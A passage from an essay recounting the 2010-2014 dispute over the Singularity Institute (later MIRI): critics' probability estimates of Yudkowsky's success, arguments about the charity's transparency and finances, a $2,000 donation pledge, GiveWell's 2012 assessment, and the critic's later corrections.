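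Other readers disputed the premises. They argued that claim 6 is doubtful because farmers and chip designers also keep a technological civilisation running. They also argued that a successful project would draw on philosophy and mathematics by people who never had Friendly AI in mind, so many of them satisfy claim 4 without knowing it.

The analysis also leaves out part of Multifoliaterose's worry. Although Yudkowsky's character can't make AI more or less dangerous, it can affect how he weighs the evidence that AI is dangerous. Multifoliaterose had written that the institute seemed to outsiders to operate on beliefs Yudkowsky had constructed to make himself look good. If so, claims 1 to 3 would also be biased, and anyone who had accepted them on his word would have to reconsider them.

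### One chance in a billion

Multifoliaterose then put the probability of Yudkowsky "succeeding in playing a critical role" in his Friendly AI project below 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion), and possibly much lower. He thought Yudkowsky had greatly underestimated the difficulty.

Yudkowsky wrote that he wished the laws of argument let him declare that his opponent had blown himself up. He asked what Multifoliaterose thought he knew about Friendly AI that Yudkowsky didn't. Several readers were disappointed that a man who had just criticised overconfidence would state such an extreme figure. One offered a rough alternative:

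- a 10 percent chance that human-level AI is easy enough to build within a few decades;
- a 1 percent chance that, if so, a team of supergeniuses could build the Friendly kind first;
- a 10 percent chance that Yudkowsky assembles such a team.

Multiplied together, these give 10⁻⁴, which is 100,000 times the critic's ceiling. The same reader pointed out that the critic could not get back to 10⁻⁹ simply by doubting this model. Suppose he is 90 percent sure of a model that gives 10⁻⁹ and allows 10 percent for one that gives 10⁻⁴. His overall estimate is then

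0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁵.

The model that gives the higher probability contributes nearly all of the combined estimate. To keep his estimate near one in a billion, Multifoliaterose would have to be almost certain that every such model was wrong. He replied that remarks like these could justify nearly anything, and promised to explain later.

In another discussion, a commenter split the estimate into two factors: the chance that human-level AI arrives in the not-too-distant future, and the chance that Yudkowsky plays a critical role if it does. The commenter put the first at 0.8 but would accept a figure as low as 10⁻². Even then, the second must be below 10⁻⁷ for the product to be below 10⁻⁹. If there are ten critical roles, filled at random, this requires more than 100 million candidates as well qualified as Yudkowsky. The commenter counted only 3.3 million people in all computing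 and mathematical occupations.

Multifoliaterose gave two answers. The first was that productivity in pure mathematics varies by many orders of magnitude, so chance would not decide who fills the roles, and he doubted that the institute's researchers were near the top. The second was that the calculation assumed the first human-level AI would be friendly. The second answer is a good one because the calculation left out the chance of a friendly outcome. Spreading ten roles over 3.3 million people gives each a chance of about 3 × 10⁻⁶, and multiplying by 10⁻² gives 3 × 10⁻⁸. If the chance of a friendly outcome is below one in 30, the result falls under one in a billion. But this estimate uses the most pessimistic figure at every step, including the assumption that every programmer and statistician is as likely as Yudkowsky to work on the problem. The commenter guessed that perhaps one in 100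 of them had heard of it.

Someone else defended the estimate by observing that three independent hurdles, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being cleared, are enough to produce it. The arithmetic is correct, but as someone noted in reply, one has to be virtually certain that such hurdles exist, not just find them plausible.

It was also unclear what the estimate referred to. One commenter joked that on one reading the probability was already 1, since Yudkowsky was the institute's main researcher and so had a critical role in its project. Another reader asked how the figure fitted with Multifoliaterose's remark about 99.99 percent of the population, and whether it meant that success would take a billion researchers of Yudkowsky's calibre. The user Tyrrel_MacAllister replied by comparing the project to getting a couch down the stairs, which one person has almost no chance of doing but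 two people may well manage. Multifoliaterose said this was a significant part of his thinking. He favoured a larger and more diverse research community, and wanted the institute to collaborate with existing institutions.

The two statements are compatible for another reason. If success would save seven billion people, a one-in-a-billion chance of success would save seven lives in expectation, by the method Beckstead had used on GiveWell's blog. Few people's jobs do as much good. The estimate was therefore a much stronger argument against Yudkowsky's being uniquely important than against his doing the work.

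In October, Multifoliaterose restated the claim more narrowly in *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*. He had meant Yudkowsky's attempt, with a group of a dozen or fewer people, to build a Friendly AI that would "go FOOM", meaning improve itself very rapidly to far beyond human ability. He had not meant Yudkowsky's advocacy and networking, which he thought might be valuable. When asked for a new figure, he said he wanted to explain his reasoning first and doubted that people could put numbers on such small probabilities. The narrower claim is easier to defend, but it does little to close the gap between the two numbers, because the estimate of 10⁻⁴ had also concerned a small team.

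MIRI has since turned away from the plan. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, and that it hoped for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. This outcome can't settle the dispute, because failure was overwhelmingly likely whether the chance of success was 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁹.

### What the institute conceded in 2012

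Less than two years after the exchange, Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, wrote in *The Singularity Institute's Arrogance Problem* (2012) that the institute seemed too arrogant and perhaps was. He had recently published examples from his own life to show that training in rationality could help people, and some readers had taken them as boasting. He asked for the worst examples of the institute's arrogance and for advice on what to do about it.

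He also quoted a friend who had held back from donating until meeting someone from the institute in person, partly because of Yudkowsky's manner. The friend said that academic mathematicians rely on their achievements to show their ability, so someone who claims world-class mathematical ability without technical publications is hard to take seriously. This supports what Multifoliaterose had reported about his fellow graduate students, and the friend ended up on the institute's side. But commenters on *The Singularity Institute's Arrogance Problem* asked around and could not find anyone who remembered Yudkowsky making such a claim. They recalled him wishing he were better at mathematics. As with "the most important person in human history", listeners may have been reacting to a stronger claim than the one he had made.

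One reader asked what the institute would look like if its members had invented their ideas as a cover for fundraising. They would hide their finances, avoid prominent people and charge heavily for courses, and the institute did none of these things. The user private_messaging replied that this test would identify swindlers but not people who had deceived themselves. Such people would see greatness in anything that might be great, but would have produced nothing that was definitely great, such as a new solution to a well-known problem. Other readers wanted the institute to publish formal mathematical results, which would have been evidence against both fraud and self-deception.

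Muehlhauser also partly conceded a point about donations. A reader objected to the claim that the institute offered donors the highest expected return of any charity, and Muehlhauser could not remember where anyone had made it. After another user found the source, Muehlhauser agreed that it contained the claim and said that Yudkowsky tended to be "more forceful on this than I am". Muehlhauser was less certain that a donation to the institute would reduce existential risk more than one to the Future of Humanity Institute.

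## The institute's record: transparency, donations and the critic's later corrections

A donor comparing the Singularity Institute with other charities needs to know what it does with its money and whether its work succeeds. In *Transparency and Accountability*, the last of his four posts, Multifoliaterose argued that the institute gave donors too little of this information and that they should stop donating until it provided more.

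### The case for openness

Multifoliaterose began with Robin Hanson's view that people's real goals often differ from the ones they profess, and he thought the gap was especially wide in charity. Roko had written that markets reward people for being useful to strangers, but nothing comparable rewards charities for doing good. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, had argued in a guest post for GiveWell that complex projects go wrong by default. He thought charities were especially vulnerable because the people they serve can't tell donors directly whether the help is working. Karnofsky had written privately that he avoided jobs with little accountability because people shouldn't trust themselves too much.

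Multifoliaterose also cited the physicist Richard Feynman's warning that the easiest person to fool is yourself. Outsiders are harder to fool, so a charity that lets them inspect its work is less likely to deceive itself. He concluded that donors should "assume the worst" about charities that are not open and accountable.

This is a good argument for openness, but many LessWrong readers already agreed with the institute, so publishing more for them would have been a weak check on self-deception.

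Multifoliaterose thought that Yudkowsky, like anyone else, might have unconscious motives that led him to act as though he were cheating donors, but did not accuse him of doing so consciously. To show how the institute looked to others, he quoted a private message from a reader who suspected "a sophisticated scam". The reader then explained in the comments that the message had gone on to call this a crazy conspiracy theory, and that he was sometimes just trolling. The quotation is therefore poor evidence that the institute had a public-relations problem.

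In the first version of the post, Multifoliaterose recommended VillageReach and StopTB, the health charities at the top of GiveWell's rankings, over the institute, even for donors who cared most about the far future. In the edited version, he told donors to use a donor-advised fund, an account for setting money aside for charity and choosing the recipients later. They could then wait for an existential-risk charity that was open and accountable. He also asked the institute to publish a page listing its mistakes, as GiveWell did.

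### Was the institute opaque?

Yvain thought the post was vague and gave only one concrete example, the institute's lack of a list of its mistakes. As far as he knew, GiveWell was about the only charity that had such a list. Anyone could watch the Singularity Summit talks online, and although the institute could publish more financial records, Yvain doubted that this was the real objection. He also thought the critic was asking for something impossible. A charity that treats tuberculosis can count cases prevented per dollar, but nobody could have measured the Manhattan Project in "cities destroyed per year" while it was under way.

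Yvain's comparison works for final results, but a research project can still report intermediate ones. The Manhattan Project, for example, had a working reactor in 1942, well before it had a bomb. The institute could have named results it expected within a year or two and then reported whether it had reached them.

Multifoliaterose repeated that the institute had not justified its focus on AI, and added that it had trouble connecting with professional science. He also thought its staff dismissed criticism too readily, and contrasted Yudkowsky's replies with Karnofsky's patient exchanges with GiveWell's critics. In the institute's favour, he noted that Vassar had corresponded with him at length and that nobody had removed his posts. Jasen, a staff member, had also thanked him privately for the first two posts and told him that the institute planned to address their points. Multifoliaterose's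 complaints were reasonable but went well beyond what most readers would understand by transparency, which helps explain Yvain's puzzlement.

Multifoliaterose said he didn't even know how much money the institute received in a year. A commenter replied that anyone could see its tax returns by registering for free with GuideStar, a database of charities, although the latest seemed to be from 2008. Someone who had run a small non-profit recommended publishing the whole general ledger every year, which took little work. Another reader found a breakdown of funding by grant on the institute's website, where donors could also earmark their gifts. This reader thought that Yudkowsky was deliberately secretive, and could not find what share of donations paid for his undisclosed work.

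Airedale accused Multifoliaterose of collecting the strongest arguments against the institute and leaving out the evidence in its favour. Multifoliaterose had not mentioned the Summit, the institute's academic papers or its published list of 2009 achievements. According to that list, Yudkowsky was turning his essays into a book on rationality, and Airedale asked how rewriting public essays could be insufficiently transparent. Airedale had also raised concerns with the institute about accountability, but felt that such a one-sided post forced readers like Airedale to defend the institute.

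Multifoliaterose replied that he knew the institute had done good things, and that he had focused on its shortcomings to encourage improvement. When the user wedrifid asked what he saw as good, he credited Yudkowsky with making people, himself included, think more about existential risk. He added that LessWrong helped clever people meet, and that he had learned most of what he knew about the institute's other good work from Shulman.

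### Where should the money go instead?

Shulman, a visiting fellow at the institute, called the comparison with VillageReach baffling. He argued that if another dollar for the institute increased the risk of extinction, a donor who cared only about that risk would do better to burn the money, and VillageReach was irrelevant. If the dollar reduced the risk significantly, VillageReach could hardly compete, because its effect on extinction risk was at most slight and indirect. He suggested instead the Future of Humanity Institute, a donor-advised fund for existential risk, a GiveWell programme on the subject, or gifts that depended on greater openness. Multifoliaterose called the points fair and edited his post to include one of these options in his final advice to donors.

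Airedale asked why someone interested in existential risk had spent so much time on the Singularity Institute and none on the Oxford institute. Multifoliaterose said he had come across the Singularity Institute first. The Oxford institute looked highly credible to him, but he doubted it could use more money. Airedale had heard informally that it could pay for another researcher.

Multifoliaterose had given to VillageReach partly to signal that he cared about accountability. A commenter objected that this wasted the money by his own standards, since he could send the same signal by paying into a fund and announcing what a charity must do to receive it. Multifoliaterose liked the idea, but someone noted that the fund they were discussing required $5,000 to open and at least $60 a year in fees, which made it less convenient for a graduate student.

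Yvain also objected to waiting because, while rewarding open charities might improve the whole sector, that would be useless if AI destroyed the world first. Multifoliaterose agreed that a high enough expected value could justify an exception, but doubted that the institute had shown its expected value was that high. A donor-advised fund makes sense if a better charity is likely to appear soon, or if the institute is likely to change to get the money. Otherwise it only delays whatever good the money could do.

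### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky began his first reply, "I have difficulty taking this seriously. Someone else can respond to it," but went on to argue that assuming the worst was irrational and that Multifoliaterose had not stated how much openness would be enough. He predicted that Multifoliaterose would now examine everything the institute did and set the standard above it. He challenged Multifoliaterose to define "the worst", bet on it, and name a neutral party to inspect the institute's finances. He also wrote that the institute had become more transparent under Vassar, and that no amount of transparency would satisfy someone motivated to argue against it.

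The point about the missing standard was a good one, and Multifoliaterose later accepted it. But Jordan, a monthly donor, wrote that Yudkowsky's reply had "done more to persuade me to stop" donating than anything else. Jordan thought parts of the reply were valid, but objected to its opening dismissal and to Yudkowsky's accusing Multifoliaterose of moving a standard before Multifoliaterose had done so. Another supporter, who knew the field but couldn't judge the institute's effectiveness, had relied on how well Yudkowsky handled criticism and now wanted more concrete evidence. These reactions support the reputation argument more directly than reports about acquaintances do, although these readers were still interested in extinction risk and had lost confidence only in the institute.

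Yudkowsky later wrote that the conversation made him tired. He had been through debates about his psychology before and thought nothing good had ever come of them. He felt that people held him to "an absurdly high standard", expecting him to show the right amount of modesty while he also had to argue for enough funding. He wrote that he had never signed up to solve public-relations problems, and that anyone who thought the institute needed a brilliant publicist could pay for one.

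One reader said this comment had done more than anything else recently to restore their confidence, and advised spending any such money on peer-reviewed research instead of a publicist. Another sympathised but expected the standards to keep rising, since Yudkowsky was "trying to build god" and people would examine every word more harshly as he got closer. A third didn't see why poor social skills should prevent valuable research, provided the institute made clear that Yudkowsky did not speak for it.

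### The $2,000 pledge

A commenter said it is easy to spend other people's money and asked Multifoliaterose how much he would contribute to the cost of the openness he wanted. He replied that he had recently given VillageReach 10 percent of his income and would give to the institute if it convinced him it would use the money well. After an hour's thought, he promised to give the institute $2,000 in a year if it had earned a two-star GiveWell rating by then for donors interested in existential risk. If GiveWell had not evaluated the institute by then, the offer would stand.

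Multifoliaterose had originally added a second condition, that Yudkowsky apologise for and qualify some remarks XiXiDu had attributed to him in videos Multifoliaterose had not seen. A member of the institute's staff pointed out that XiXiDu had written summaries, not quotations, and that Yudkowsky had made clear he meant the value of contributions at the margin. Someone else noted that in one video Yudkowsky had predicted that a billion dollars of funding would be counterproductive. Multifoliaterose dropped the condition and apologised for spreading a misinterpretation.

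The staff member welcomed the offer. Vassar and Anna Salamon, another staff member, had already corresponded with Karnofsky about an evaluation. But GiveWell did not know how to judge work on existential risk objectively, and the staff member admitted that the institute did not either, "at least not directly". The staff member asked whether Multifoliaterose would consider other criteria if GiveWell declined to endorse any charity in the field. Multifoliaterose said he would, and added that GiveWell put too much weight on demonstrated impact and might be missing some of the best opportunities. The pledge gave the institute a public target, as Yudkowsky had demanded, but whether the institute could reach it depended largely on GiveWell.

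### The critic's corrections

On 1 October, in *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, Multifoliaterose listed eight mistakes he had made in the series. He had started it during the Summit, let his anger at the first comments drive the last two posts, and shown no draft to a supporter of the institute who could have corrected him. He had given too little praise, and had criticised Yudkowsky personally before trying a more general argument. He had also stated his very low estimate of Yudkowsky's chances without first giving reasons, left his idea of transparency unclear, and brought in developing-world charities without explaining why.

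Multifoliaterose's correction about transparency changed his argument most. Before looking at evidence about a particular charity, GiveWell assumes that it probably achieves far less than it promises. Multifoliaterose shared this view and thought it applied even more strongly to existential risk. He cited the user prase, who had argued that people have nothing fixed to check their biases against when a cause is so distant and speculative. He agreed with Yudkowsky that literally assuming the worst was irrational. He had meant that opaque charities are considerably worse than they look, and that giving to one has a slightly positive expected value, far below that of giving to the best transparent charity.

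That version is much easier to defend. It also means that his general distrust of opaque charities could not support the first post's claim that donations to the institute did net harm, so he still needed the reputation argument for that.

He also said he had made the original recommendation because he believed that supporting GiveWell's charities would strengthen a culture of effective giving and so reduce existential risk in the long run. He admitted that no reader could have guessed this.

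After publishing the posts, Multifoliaterose talked at length with Shulman. He learned that he had misunderstood some of the institute's policies, which now looked better to him, and that he had not known about some activities with significant positive expected value. He did not name the policies or activities, so readers could not tell which of his criticisms were no longer justified. It is also unclear who was at fault for what he didn't know. He had already corresponded with the institute's president without learning of these activities, which suggests that the institute communicated poorly, but he had also overlooked or left out information on its website.

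He maintained that his concerns were sincere and that some of the staff's actions had been harmful in expectation. He did not withdraw his low estimate for Yudkowsky's small-team project or his call for openness.

### GiveWell's examination

Karnofsky's doubts about the institute predated Multifoliaterose's posts, but the two were not wholly independent judges, since Multifoliaterose drew on GiveWell's thinking. Karnofsky did, however, question the staff directly, and he published notes from a February interview with Jasen Murray, who ran the fellows programme, and others at the institute (Karnofsky 2011).

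The staff described their projects and gave rough figures. The institute spent about $500,000 a year and had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, of which Peter Thiel had given $250,000, or 36 to 50 percent. Vassar earned $60,000 and Yudkowsky $80,000. The staff had no immediate plans for more funding, although a Friendly AI project might eventually need several million dollars a year. Karnofsky wrote on GiveWell's blog that by January 2012 representatives had indicated that the institute could use more money, but had shown no interest in explaining how.

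In the interview, Karnofsky agreed that unfriendly AI was an existential risk but was not convinced this team could do much about it. He wanted to see achievements that many people attempt and few manage, such as patents, successful products or notable publications. The staff said they were trying to publish in academic journals. They explained that the institute had often changed direction, and that Yudkowsky had abandoned a programming language called Flare after deciding it was the wrong problem. They were wary of commercial AI work because useful techniques could also help someone build an unfriendly AI. Karnofsky suggested harmless areas such as speech recognition and translation. The staff disagreed but said they were still discussing it.

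The institute's accounts got a more favourable review that April. In *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), a LessWrong user who was unaffiliated with the institute and had never donated to it went through its tax filings from 2002 to 2009. The user judged its use of funds "highly efficient", found that the Summit roughly broke even, and became much more likely to donate. But the institute depended heavily on Thiel and a few other large donors, and its reserves would not cover a year's expenses. It had also reported a theft of $118,803 in 2009. Yudkowsky corrected an error about his pay in the comments, and several readers said that seeing the figures made them more likely to give. These comments slightly support Multifoliaterose's prediction that openness would attract donations.

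Karnofsky published his fullest assessment, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, in 2012. He explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute, so the condition of the $2,000 pledge was still not met. Unlike Multifoliaterose, he argued in detail about AI itself. He thought that building an AI to pursue "Friendly" goals would very probably end in catastrophe, because its designers would be relying on an untested theory. He preferred "tool" AI, which would calculate the best action and show it to a person instead of carrying it out, much as Google Maps displays a route. He concluded that the institute's work, if it affected the risk of extinction at all, would increase that risk.

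Karnofsky found that the organisation made weak arguments, had few impressive endorsements and did little to test its own abilities. Staff had cited Thiel as a prominent supporter, but Karnofsky knew of no public statement by Thiel endorsing the institute's specific views. Staff had also named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who had looked for a good rebuttal of the institute's ideas and found none. Karnofsky spoke with Tallinn at length and remained unconvinced. He was also troubled by the theft, which amounted to 22 percent of the year's budget of $541,080, and had seen no satisfactory public account of it.

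He thought the institute's new strategic plan and monthly updates had improved its openness, but they contained no clear measures by which donors could judge it. He also wrote that he had used only information the institute had made public. By 2012, then, an outsider could learn enough about the institute to judge it harshly, and what they learned was a larger problem than any lack of openness. He advised donors committed to reducing existential risk to use a donor-advised fund, and thought that withholding money from the institute would probably serve its mission better than giving it.

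Muehlhauser, who had read a draft, generally agreed that Karnofsky's complaints were correct, especially about past competence, or that the institute had not answered them clearly in writing. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he recalled that when he became executive director and phoned the institute's advisers, most said the institute had never asked for their advice. He had solved most problems by reading what experts recommended, consulting people who had dealt with the same problem, and following their advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he himself had lacked the ability to run the organisation.

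### The note of 2014

In February 2014 Multifoliaterose added a note to *Transparency and Accountability*. He wrote that he had miscommunicated by not explaining his thinking in enough detail, and that the post carried needlessly negative connotations. He also wrote that the institute, by then called MIRI, had "evolved substantially" since 2010 and that his criticisms no longer applied to it, but he did not say they had been wrong when he made them.

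He had very probably worked for MIRI by then. *Can we know what to do about AI?* (Muehlhauser and Sinick, 2013) contains emails about a research project that Muehlhauser had asked Jonah Sinick to take on. The name fits the "Jonah S." of the 2010 comments on GiveWell's blog. In his introduction, Sinick explained that MIRI wanted him to develop an objection to its own mission: how can anyone know what to do about AI so far in advance? If Sinick was the critic, he knew MIRI better in 2014 than in 2010, but he also had a working relationship with it that the note does not mention.
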